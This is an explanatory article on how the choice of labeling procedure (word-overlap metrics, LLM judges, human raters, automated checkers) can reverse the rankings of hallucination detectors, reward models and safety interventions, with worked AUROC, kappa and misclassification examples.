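# How the choice of labeling procedure changes which oversight method looks best

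## Labels, label sources and how oversight methods are ranked

An oversight method is a technique for finding, scoring or reducing bad behavior by an AI system. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Their bad behavior ranges from giving a wrong date to giving usable instructions for making a poison. Developers usually choose among the many oversight methods by testing them on responses already labeled as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless, or better or worse than another response. The procedure that assigns these labels is called a label source.

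In a typical comparison, researchers put a fixed list of questions to a model, and a label source assigns a label to each response. Each oversight method scores the responses without access to the labels. A statistic measures how well each method's scores agree with the labels, and the method with the best statistic ranks first.

At that last step, the labels stand in for the truth. When a label is wrong, a method loses credit for judging that response correctly or gains credit for judging it incorrectly. Changing only the label source can therefore reverse the order of two methods, which is called a ranking reversal. A contrast is the reported difference between two methods or conditions, and a ranking reversal flips its sign.

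### The methods under comparison

Detectors score a response for how likely it is to be bad. Many look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or made up, by estimating how uncertain the model was. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) sorts these detectors by what they need. Some need a single response. Perplexity, for example, is higher when the model gave low average probability to the words it produced. Others need several responses to the same question. Semantic entropy groups these responses by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on the model's internal activations using labeled answers, so the source of the labels affects a probe before anyone tests it.

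Reward models score the quality of responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give better answers. In a debate protocol, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Researchers check whether the judge reaches the right answer more often with the debate than without it.

Safety interventions, such as extra training or a filter on incoming requests, change the responses and produce no score to compare with the labels. Researchers run the model with and without the intervention and count the responses labeled harmful in each condition, so the measurement consists entirely of labels.

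### Four label sources

A label source includes the model and prompt (if an LLM does the labeling), the threshold that turns a continuous score into a yes or no, the written rubric, and the rule for combining votes, as well as the tool itself. Label sources vary widely between papers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the protocols of 14 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Five took labels from ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores, five from an LLM judge, and two from human raters.

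**Reference-similarity metrics** score how closely an answer matches a stored reference answer. They cost almost nothing to run and take only the two texts as input. ROUGE-L counts the words that the texts share in the same order. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that reflects its meaning in context, then matches it to the most similar word in the other text. Neither metric can establish whether a statement missing from the reference is true. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the ROUGE family of metrics for grading summaries. At the time, a simple manual evaluation on the scale of a research conference would have taken over 3,000 hours of human work.

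**LLM judges** are language models prompted to label or compare responses. A judge relies on what is in the prompt and what it retained from training. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, gave its judge the question, the reference and the model's answer, and had it choose between correct, incorrect and refuse. A judge can recognize a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, and it is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, about a tenth of a cent each. They paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. But a judge's labels are less fixed than those from a word count. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that a label can change when researchers run the same judge again, reword the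 prompt or switch to another model family.

**Human raters** can look things up and apply rules that require judgment. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit account of how they labeled 900 answers. The rater reads the question, picks out each specific claim in the answer, and reads the reference. The answer counts as a hallucination if the reference contradicts any claim, or if it leaves a claim open and outside sources show that claim to be false. Their guidelines use the example question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference "Paris". "Lyon" is a hallucination, and so is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the added detail is false even though the main answer is correct. "I am not sure" is unhelpful but passes because it asserts nothing false.

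Careful labeling takes money and time. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and LLMs can tell singular from plural "they", paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. Keeping only some workers' responses raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, and each hundred took one to two hours. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Experts needed over an hour on average to compare finished work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. Researchers who cannot afford this for every response can pay for a trusted sample, a smaller set labeled with more care, and use it to check or correct the cheaper labels.

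**Verifiable checks** produce a label with a fixed test. For example, a program is run on prepared inputs and its outputs are compared with the expected ones, or a script extracts the final number from a solution and compares it with the answer key. Such tests are easy to run, but a good one may be hard to write, and many questions have none. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind because the label has no adjustable parameters and does not vary from run to run.

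Real checkers fall somewhat short of that ideal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that checkers that compare answers fail mostly by rejecting correct ones. One rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) on a set of mathematics problems, and no false positives. The cause can be trivial. *TinyV* (2025) includes a case where a checker rejected "f(x)=2x" because the answer key had a space between the 2 and the x. Configuration also matters, since four setups of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. Tests that run code tend instead to let faulty programs through. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

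### Turning labels into a ranking

For detectors the usual statistic is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. To compute it by hand, take every possible pair of one bad and one good response. Count 1 if the bad response has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and average over the pairs:

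AUROC = P(score of bad > score of good) + ½ · P(score of bad = score of good)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank responses backwards. AUROC is popular partly because it needs no cutoff for the detector's own scores. But it needs yes-or-no labels, so a continuous similarity score must first be converted into labels with a threshold.

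Pairwise accuracy plays the same role for reward models. The label source determines which of two responses to the same prompt counts as better, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives that response the higher score. If raters prefer one response and the reward model scores the other higher, the pair counts as an error, even if a confident tone misled the raters.

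Safety interventions are commonly evaluated by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the model's response as compliance. If a judge labels 30 of 100 responses as compliance before an intervention and 12 of 100 after it, the rate falls from 30% to 12%. This 18-point drop is reliable only to the extent that the judge labels responses consistently across the two conditions. When label error rates differ between the methods, models or conditions being compared, this is called differential error.

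### ROUGE-L by hand

ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score in work on hallucination detectors, F1, is their harmonic mean:

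F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is again "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The texts share one word out of the answer's six, so precision is 1/6, and recall is 1/1. F1 is (2 × 1/6) / (7/6) = 2/7, or 0.29. *The Illusion of Progress* follows a common rule and counts answers below 0.3 as hallucinations, so this correct answer would narrowly be labeled a hallucination.

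"Not Paris" scores much higher and passes. It shares one of its two words with the reference answer, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 1/(3/2) = 0.67.

When the reference is a single word, an answer of *n* words that contains it once scores 2/(*n* + 1), so such answers longer than five words fall below the 0.3 threshold even if they are correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most references in the question sets they examined were one or two words long.

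Moving the threshold cannot repair this case, because the wrong answer has the higher score, and any cutoff that admits the full sentence admits "Not Paris" as well. Recall alone does not separate them, since both answers score 1. (In Lin's original evaluations of summaries only recall counted, so the length of the candidate text did not affect the score as it does here.)

*The Illusion of Progress* gives real examples of both errors. A model wrote that *Pride and Prejudice* "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", where the reference was "1813", and the extra length lowered its ROUGE-L score. Another answer gave "23 episodes" for a television season that had 24. Half the words match, so F1 is 0.50, which passes at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the label depends on whether a score equal to the threshold passes. Valjakka and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues,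 in a 2024 detector paper, accept answers that score at least 0.5, which would make "23 episodes" correct, while Chen and colleagues, in another, require more than 0.5, which would make it a hallucination.

### A ranking reversal on four answers

Four answers are enough to reverse a ranking. The detector scores in the following example were chosen to produce a reversal, so the example shows how one works but not how often one happens. The question and the reference are the same as before. The length detector counts words and treats longer answers as more suspect. The uncertainty detector scores each answer by how unsure the model was.

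| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L label at 0.3 | True label | Length detector | Uncertainty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.29 | bad | good | 6 | 0.20 |
| B: "Paris" | 1.00 | good | good | 1 | 0.30 |
| C: "Lyon" | 0.00 | bad | bad | 1 | 0.80 |
| D: "The capital of France is Lyon" | 0.00 | bad | bad | 6 | 0.25 |

Under the ROUGE-L labels only B is good, so AUROC depends on how each detector scores B against A, C and D. The length detector scores A and D above B and ties on C, so its AUROC is (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83. The uncertainty detector scores C above B but A and D below it, so its AUROC is 1/3 = 0.33, which is worse than chance.

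Under the true labels, A and B are good and C and D are bad, which gives four pairs of one good and one bad answer. The length detector gets D against B right, gets C against A wrong, and ties on the other two, for (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.50, which is chance level. The uncertainty detector orders every pair correctly except D against B, for 3/4 = 0.75. The responses and detector scores are the same as before, and only the label on answer A has changed.

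That one label helps the length detector because answer length affects both the detector's score and ROUGE-L's mistake. A feature that influences both a method's scores and the errors in the labels is called a mutual bias. Detectors used in practice can also depend on length. For example, one that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer generally reports more uncertainty for longer answers, because each probability is below 1. Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of real detectors also changes with the label source.

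### Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings

Researchers who want to know whether a cheap label source can replace an expensive one usually begin by counting how often the two give the same label. Raw agreement flatters a label source when one label dominates. If 95 of 100 responses are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with the truth 95% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

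κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the all-harmless judge, chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. In the four-answer example, the ROUGE-L labels match the true labels on three of the four answers. Three-quarters of the answers are bad according to ROUGE-L and half are bad according to the true labels, so chance agreement is ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ½ = ½, and κ is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5.

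Percent agreement and κ can differ widely on real data. Two of Valjakka and colleagues' raters agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers, with a κ of 0.808. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behavior toward users, an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a κ of 0.71. The human raters agreed with one another on 88.9%, with a κ of 0.76, and the judge's figure means little without that comparison. Similarly, Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader matched experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts matched each other (71%).

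Labelers may also work from different information. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports 96.2% agreement between its automated rater and human experts, compared with 99.8% among the experts. Only the experts had the original task materials, so the 96.2% figure partly depends on whether the grading rubric was complete enough to use without them.

Two sets of labels can mostly agree and still rank methods differently. ROUGE-L agreed with the truth on three of the four answers above, yet it reversed the order of the two detectors. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. This simple form assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1. The two detectors form a single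 pair, and its order is reversed, so τ is −1.

Five methods form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives a Kendall's τ of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The swap lowers τ by the same amount whether it involves the top two methods or the bottom two, although only a swap at the top changes which method a developer would pick.

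## Which label errors change a ranking

In the four-answer example, one wrong label reversed the order of two detectors. Many label errors only move every method's score toward chance, without changing the order. Errors can change a ranking when they depend on the methods or conditions being compared, and even a label source with high overall accuracy can make such errors.

### Random flips

Suppose half of the responses are truly bad, and a label source flips each label with probability *p*, regardless of the response. Then a share *p* of the responses labeled bad are good responses with flipped labels, and the responses labeled good have the same error rate.

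AUROC compares a response labeled bad with a response labeled good. Such a pair can arise in three ways:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − *p*)². The detector gives the bad response the higher score with probability *A*, its true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability *p*². The detector now gets credit only for ordering the two responses incorrectly, which it does with probability 1 − *A*.
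- One label is right and the other is wrong, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Both responses then belong to the same true class, and the detector has an even chance of scoring either one higher.

Adding the three cases gives a straight line:

measured AUROC = (1 − *p*)²*A* + *p*²(1 − *A*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With 10% of labels flipped at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures 0.74, and one with 0.70 measures 0.66. With 30% flipped, they measure 0.62 and 0.58. Every detector moves toward 0.5, but the better one stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. The same formula applies to pairwise accuracy for reward models. If a label source flips a fraction *p* of preferences at random, a reward model that picks the better response with probability *A* matches the label with probability *A*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *A*)*p*.

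Ielanskyi and colleagues, who derive the AUROC formula, note that the estimate is not consistent. As the test set grows, it converges to 0.74 instead of the true 0.80. Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC under random errors as noisy but unbiased, but their own appendix shows that these errors move it toward 0.5. Random errors change the detectors' AUROC values but, on average, preserve their order.

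Real test sets rarely have balanced classes. Let *a* be the share of responses labeled bad that truly are bad, and *b* the share of responses labeled good that truly are good. The same three cases then give

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5)

This is a simpler form of an expression in Santilli and colleagues' appendix. Its graph is still a straight line, with slope *a* + *b* − 1. The slope depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector. It is positive as long as bad responses are more common among those labeled bad than among those labeled good. When the classes are balanced, *a* and *b* both equal 1 − *p*, which gives the first formula.

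The same flip rate can shrink the gap between detectors much more when the classes are unequal. If 100 of 1,000 responses are bad and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 180 responses are labeled bad, but only 90 of them are bad, so *a* is 0.50. Of the 820 labeled good, 810 are good, so *b* is 0.99. The slope is therefore 0.49, and detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 have measured AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.60. The gap between them is halved, whereas with balanced classes it would shrink by only a fifth.

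The formula also covers label sources that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. For example, a mathematics checker that rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one does not change the ranking of detectors if each detector's scores have the same distribution on the rejected correct answers as on the other correct answers.

Machine learning researchers knew of this property before LLM judges existed. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) showed that a developer can optimize AUROC without knowing how often the labels are wrong. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equivalent linear relation between noisy and clean AUROC for two sets of documents that each mix relevant and irrelevant ones. In a simulation, *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional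 label noise* (2022) compared 100 scoring functions of varying quality under clean and noisy labels. Noisy AUROC rose linearly with clean AUROC, even as the share of relevant items varied from 0.1 to 0.9.

The line describes an average over many possible sets of flips, but a real test set contains only one, which may favor one detector. Noise also narrows the gap between detectors. If their true AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.79, flipping 10% of balanced labels shrinks the gap to 0.008. On 400 responses, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.025. The detectors share part of that error because they score the same responses, but a gap of 0.008 could still easily change sign.

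Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge adds to this uncertainty. They labeled the same answers 14 times, varying the judge model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and computed an AUROC from each set of labels. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as the differences between detection methods. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. This spread includes consistent differences between judges as well as random label flips.

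### Errors related to a detector's scores

The straight line depends on wrongly labeled responses being a random draw from their true class. This assumption fails under mutual bias, such as the length bias in the four-answer example.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 answers, half are correct, and each half has equal numbers of long and short answers. A length detector, which again treats long answers as suspect, therefore has a true AUROC of 0.50. An uncertainty detector has a true AUROC of 0.70, and its scores do not depend on length. The label source marks 400 of the correct answers as incorrect and makes no other mistakes.

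| Correct answers marked incorrect | Length detector AUROC | Uncertainty detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 400 chosen at random | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 400 long ones | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In the last row, 900 of the 1,400 answers labeled incorrect are long, compared with 100 of the 600 labeled correct. The length detector gets full credit for a pair when the answer labeled incorrect is long and the other is short, which happens in 900/1,400 × 500/600 = 53.6% of pairs. It gets half credit for the 40.5% of pairs that tie, which brings its AUROC to 0.74. Both faulty sets of labels are 80% accurate, with a κ of 0.60, but only the set with errors concentrated in long answers reverses the ranking.

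Ielanskyi and colleagues analyze such errors by splitting the responses into undistorted ones, whose labels are right, and distorted ones, whose labels are wrong. Let *d*₁ be the distorted share of the responses labeled bad, and *d*₀ the distorted share of those labeled good. Their decomposition is

measured AUROC = (1 − *d*₀)(1 − *d*₁)*A*ᵤ − *d*₀*d*₁*A*ₓ + 0.5(*d*₀ + *d*₁)

Here *A*ᵤ is the detector's true AUROC on the undistorted responses and *A*ₓ its true AUROC on the distorted ones. The minus sign appears because a detector loses credit for ordering distorted responses correctly. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how many responses are distorted and on how differently the detector performs on the two groups.

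However, the last term assumes that the detector has an even chance whenever a pair has one right label and one wrong one. In the example, *d*₁ is 400/1,400 = 0.29 and *d*₀ is 0. The length detector's *A*ᵤ is 0.67, because most of the correct answers that kept their labels are short. The formula therefore gives 0.71 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.62, which would put the length detector just behind the uncertainty detector. But in a mixed pair, the mislabeled correct answer is always long and the other correct answer is usually short, so the length detector's average credit is 0.92 instead of 0.5. Using 0.92 raises its AUROC to 0.74 and moves it into the lead.

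Santilli and colleagues' argument holds without that assumption. They write the measured AUROC as a sum over the four combinations of true labels in a pair, and compare each term with its value under random errors. The terms rise if the label source tends to mistakenly mark answers correct when the detector is confident in them, and fall if its mistakes go against the detector. They conclude that the measured AUROC is above the true one in the first case and below it in the second. But for errors that favor the detector, their argument shows only that the measured AUROC is higher than it would be under random errors, which would already put it below the true AUROC for any useful detector. Errors that favor the detector can still change a ranking, because the boost differs from one detector to another.

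A larger test set does not remove the problem. With 2 million answers in the same proportions, the length detector's measured score is still 0.74. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that in health research, random error shrinks as a study grows, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the mistaken ranking looks more certain.

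Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the twelve most confident errors of a cheaper type of judge, a decision model, on each of several datasets, and checked whether three LLM judges repeated them. On every dataset but one, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict in 30 to 36 of 36 cases, compared with a baseline prediction of 13.7 to 20.4. One explanation is that the wording of the grading criterion pointed clearly to one answer, and all the judges followed it even where the reference label differed. Judges may share these confident errors more often than ordinary ones.

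Length is the best-documented source of mutual bias in detectors, but any feature that affects both the detector's scores and the labeling errors can have the same effect. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another source, since an unusual word in a correct answer can raise the model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector, because its mistakes could then affect both the labels and the scores.

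### Attack success rates

For safety interventions the result is a rate, and it depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly compliant responses that the judge labels compliant. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it labels compliant. If the model truly complies with a share α of harmful requests, then on average

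measured attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both systems comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on each system. The counts below are for 100 requests per system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
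| Truly compliant responses | 50 | 50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Compliant responses labeled compliant | 38 | 45 |
| Safe responses labeled compliant | 8 | 15 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. On system A, most of the mistakes are compliant responses that it misses, which lowers the measured compliance rate. On system B, most are safe responses that it flags, which raises the rate. These errors account for the entire 14-point difference between the systems' measured rates.

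The same error rates can also reverse a real difference. Suppose system B complies with 40 of its 100 requests. The judge correctly flags 36 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the other 60, for a measured rate of 54%. System B is 10 points safer than system A, but its measured rate is 8 points higher. With these error rates, system B would measure as safer only if it complied with fewer than 27% of requests.

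### The error of a contrast

A general rule follows from rewriting the measured rate as the true rate plus an error. False positives add to the rate and missed cases subtract from it, so the signed bias in one condition, or arm, of a comparison is

*bias* = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α

Subtracting one arm from the other gives the contrast identity:

measured contrast − true contrast = *bias*₁ − *bias*₂

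The measured contrast has the wrong sign when the difference in bias is opposite in sign to the true contrast and larger in magnitude. In the reversed example, the bias is +14 points for system B and −4 points for system A, a difference of +18 points. Adding this to the true contrast of −10 gives a measured contrast of +8.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both arms, the formula simplifies to

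measured contrast = (TPR − FPR) × true contrast

As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, equal error rates therefore shrink the measured difference, and only chance in a finite sample can reverse it. Suppose an intervention reduces true compliance from 50% to 20%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 throughout. The measured rate falls from 60% to 42%, so a 30-point improvement appears as 18 points. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, points out that equal error rates do not produce equal bias when the true rates differ. Here the bias is +10 points before the intervention and +22 after it.

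A single judge can have different error rates in the two arms, because the responses may differ in length or style and the judge may find one kind harder to label. A scorer with several parts can also treat the arms differently. Crayton considers a scorer that applies fixed rules to clear responses and sends ambiguous ones to an LLM judge. Suppose the rules have no bias and the LLM judge inflates the rate by 20 points among the responses it receives. If 10% of responses in one arm and 60% in the other go to the judge, the scorer inflates the arms' overall rates by 2 and 12 points, which creates a 10-point difference even if their true rates are equal.

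Epidemiologists worked out this algebra long before language models existed. They compare disease rates between groups using imperfect diagnoses, and they call differential error "differential misclassification". Crayton credits Bross (1954), Copeland and colleagues (1977) and Greenland (1980) with the underlying result. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the example of women who work night shifts. If they attend breast cancer screening less often, doctors will miss more of their cancers, and a comparison with other women will understate their risk.

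*The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (Goldberg, 1975) found that differences in false positive rates caused most of the bias in comparisons of two proportions. This matters most when the condition is rare, as the formula shows. If 5% of responses in each arm are truly harmful, a 5-point difference in the false positive rate moves the contrast by 4.75 points because it applies to the other 95% of responses, while a 5-point difference in the true positive rate applies only to the harmful 5% and moves it by 0.25.

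The result for equal error rates also has a long history in medicine. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* applies it to clinical trials that sort patients into responders and non-responders. Equal misclassification in the treatment and control groups pulls the difference toward zero if the misclassification is independent of other errors. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* uses the same formula for studies of medical databases and asks researchers to justify assuming equal error rates. The result is less reliable when there are more than two categories. IARC warns that misclassification across several levels of exposure can reverse the direction of a trend.

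### Why one accuracy figure cannot validate a comparison

Pooled accuracy counts all of a label source's mistakes together, so it doesn't show their direction or where they fall. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) shows that the direction can vary widely while accuracy barely changes. With a basic prompt, LLM judges were 96.6% accurate, and 81.3% of their 406 errors were too lenient. With a long prompt that included examples, they were 96.0% accurate, but only 52.4% of their 475 errors were too lenient. Lenient errors outnumbered strict ones by about 254 with the basic prompt and by about 23 with the long one.

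Crayton shows the same problem across the conditions of a single study. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported factual claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% in the Soft cue condition to 33.3% in the Spontaneous condition. It underestimated the rate of unsupported claims by 4.2 points in Soft cue and overestimated it by 14.6 points in Spontaneous. The scorer therefore measured a difference of 54 points between the two conditions, compared with 35 points according to the reference labels.

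Each condition had only 48 responses, and a statistical test did not rule out equal false positive rates (p = 0.11). The reference labels came from another LLM, so they are not ground truth either. The example shows that a pooled score can be high even when there is a large distortion, but it does not show how large the distortion usually is.

Cohen's κ has the same weakness. In the attack success example, κ is 0.60 for both systems, yet the judge still creates a 14-point difference between them. In the detector example, κ is 0.60 whether the errors fall at random or only on long answers. Reporting accuracy or κ separately for each arm is not enough either, because a judge can have the same accuracy and κ in both arms while missing more cases in one and raising more false alarms in the other.

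Pooled accuracy limits how far label errors can shift the difference in rates between two arms. The bias in an arm cannot exceed its share of wrong labels, so with equally large arms, the difference can be off by at most twice the pooled error rate. A judge whose true accuracy is 95% on the responses being compared can therefore shift the difference by up to 10 points. With that judge, a measured improvement of 30 points would keep its sign under any pattern of errors, but one of 5 points could come entirely from the judge's errors.

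## Hallucination detectors under word-overlap and LLM judge labels

Answer length causes many of ROUGE-L's mistakes and also strongly affects the scores of several popular hallucination detectors. In three studies from 2025, researchers scored the same detectors against several sets of labels, and in each study the detectors' ranking changed with the labels.

### How the detectors score an answer

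A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability. Negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, while ten such tokens give 0.35. The longer answer therefore looks more doubtful, even though every token had the same probability.

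Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the answer's *L* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Both answers in the example then have a perplexity of 1.11. Minimum token log-probability ignores everything except the least likely token.

Length-normalized entropy needs several sampled answers to the same question. It takes the average negative log-probability per token in each answer, then averages over the answers. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of samples, but a second model first checks which of them imply one another and puts those in one group. If *p*(*c*) is the total probability of group *c*, then

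semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Ten samples that all name Paris form one group, so the entropy is 0 even if their wording differs. If half the probability goes to Lyon instead, the entropy is 0.69.

EigenScore uses the model's internal vectors instead of its words. A vector represents the content of each sampled answer, and EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix. A high score means the vectors are widely scattered, which suggests that the answers differ in meaning. Two related detectors are LogDet, which measures this kind of spread within a single answer, and eRank (effective rank), which estimates how many independent directions the model's internal vectors occupy.

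Plain answer length works like the length detector in the four-answer example, but counts tokens. The theory is that a model adds filler to its answer when it lacks the relevant information.

### A different winner under each label source

*The Illusion of Progress* compares six of these detectors: perplexity, length-normalized entropy, semantic entropy, EigenScore, eRank and LogDet. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from NQ-Open (3,610 real Google searches), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 reading comprehension questions, asked without their passages). Each model gave one answer per question at low randomness, and the researchers labeled it with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also drew ten more samples per question for the detectors that need them. The table gives the detector with the highest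 AUROC in each setting.

| Model and question set | Best under ROUGE-L | Best under GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank (0.825) | Semantic entropy (0.742) |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank (0.754) | Semantic entropy (0.705) |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy (0.769) | Semantic entropy (0.832) |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank (0.925) | Semantic entropy (0.729) |
| Mistral, SQuAD | EigenScore (0.803) | Semantic entropy (0.701) |
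| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank (0.851) | Semantic entropy (0.707) |

Semantic entropy came first in all six settings under the judge's labels, but in only one under ROUGE-L. Under ROUGE-L, eRank had the highest average across the question sets for Llama (0.765, just ahead of EigenScore at 0.763), and EigenScore had the highest for Mistral (0.817). The researchers had adapted eRank as a hallucination detector themselves, and they report it as a negative result because it looked promising under ROUGE-L but did poorly under the judge's labels.

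The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 under ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 under the judge's labels. That percentage divides the difference by the lower number. The fall is 26.8 points, or 31% of the ROUGE-L value. This is still a severe loss, since perplexity lost 76% of its margin over random guessing.

It is also unclear whether high or low perplexity was treated as the sign of a hallucination. For Mistral, longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, so high perplexity should have been a poor predictor of wrong answers under ROUGE-L. Yet none of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5. The researchers may have reversed the sign of any detector that would have scored below that. If so, the detector that scored 0.852 treats the model's most confident answers as the most suspect.

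Some detectors scored higher with LLM judge labels than with word-overlap labels. For Llama, length-normalized entropy rose from an average of 0.547 to 0.617 and semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, while eRank fell from 0.765 to 0.638. These uneven changes reordered the detectors, whereas a uniform shrinkage toward 0.5 would have preserved their order.

The paper reports even larger gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), but part of that difference arises because the two label sources mark different shares of answers as hallucinations. A random detector's PR-AUC roughly equals that share, which for Mistral on NQ-Open was 92.2% under ROUGE-L and 61.0% under the judge. Semantic entropy's PR-AUC fell from 0.956 under ROUGE-L to 0.725 under the judge, but its margin over a random detector grew from 0.034 to 0.115.

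Whether the top-ranked method changed with the labels also depended on the prompt. The prompt behind the results above asked only for an answer "as briefly as possible". When the researchers added five example questions with short answers, perplexity had the highest average for Llama under both label sources (0.783 and 0.784), though EigenScore still fell from second to fourth when the labels changed. For Mistral, the leader still changed, from eRank to semantic entropy. The examples probably helped by teaching the models to answer in the format of the references, so that ROUGE-L marked fewer correct answers as wrong.

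### Length in the labels and in the detectors

Without the examples, Mistral often gave long answers despite the request for brevity. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct, so the two labels differed on at least 31% of the answers. The researchers found that ROUGE-L's most common error was penalizing long answers. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right.

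When ROUGE-L labels only one answer in thirteen correct, and those are mostly short, a detector can get a high AUROC by picking out the short answers, as answer length alone does. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Best of the six detectors | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.817 | 0.712 |

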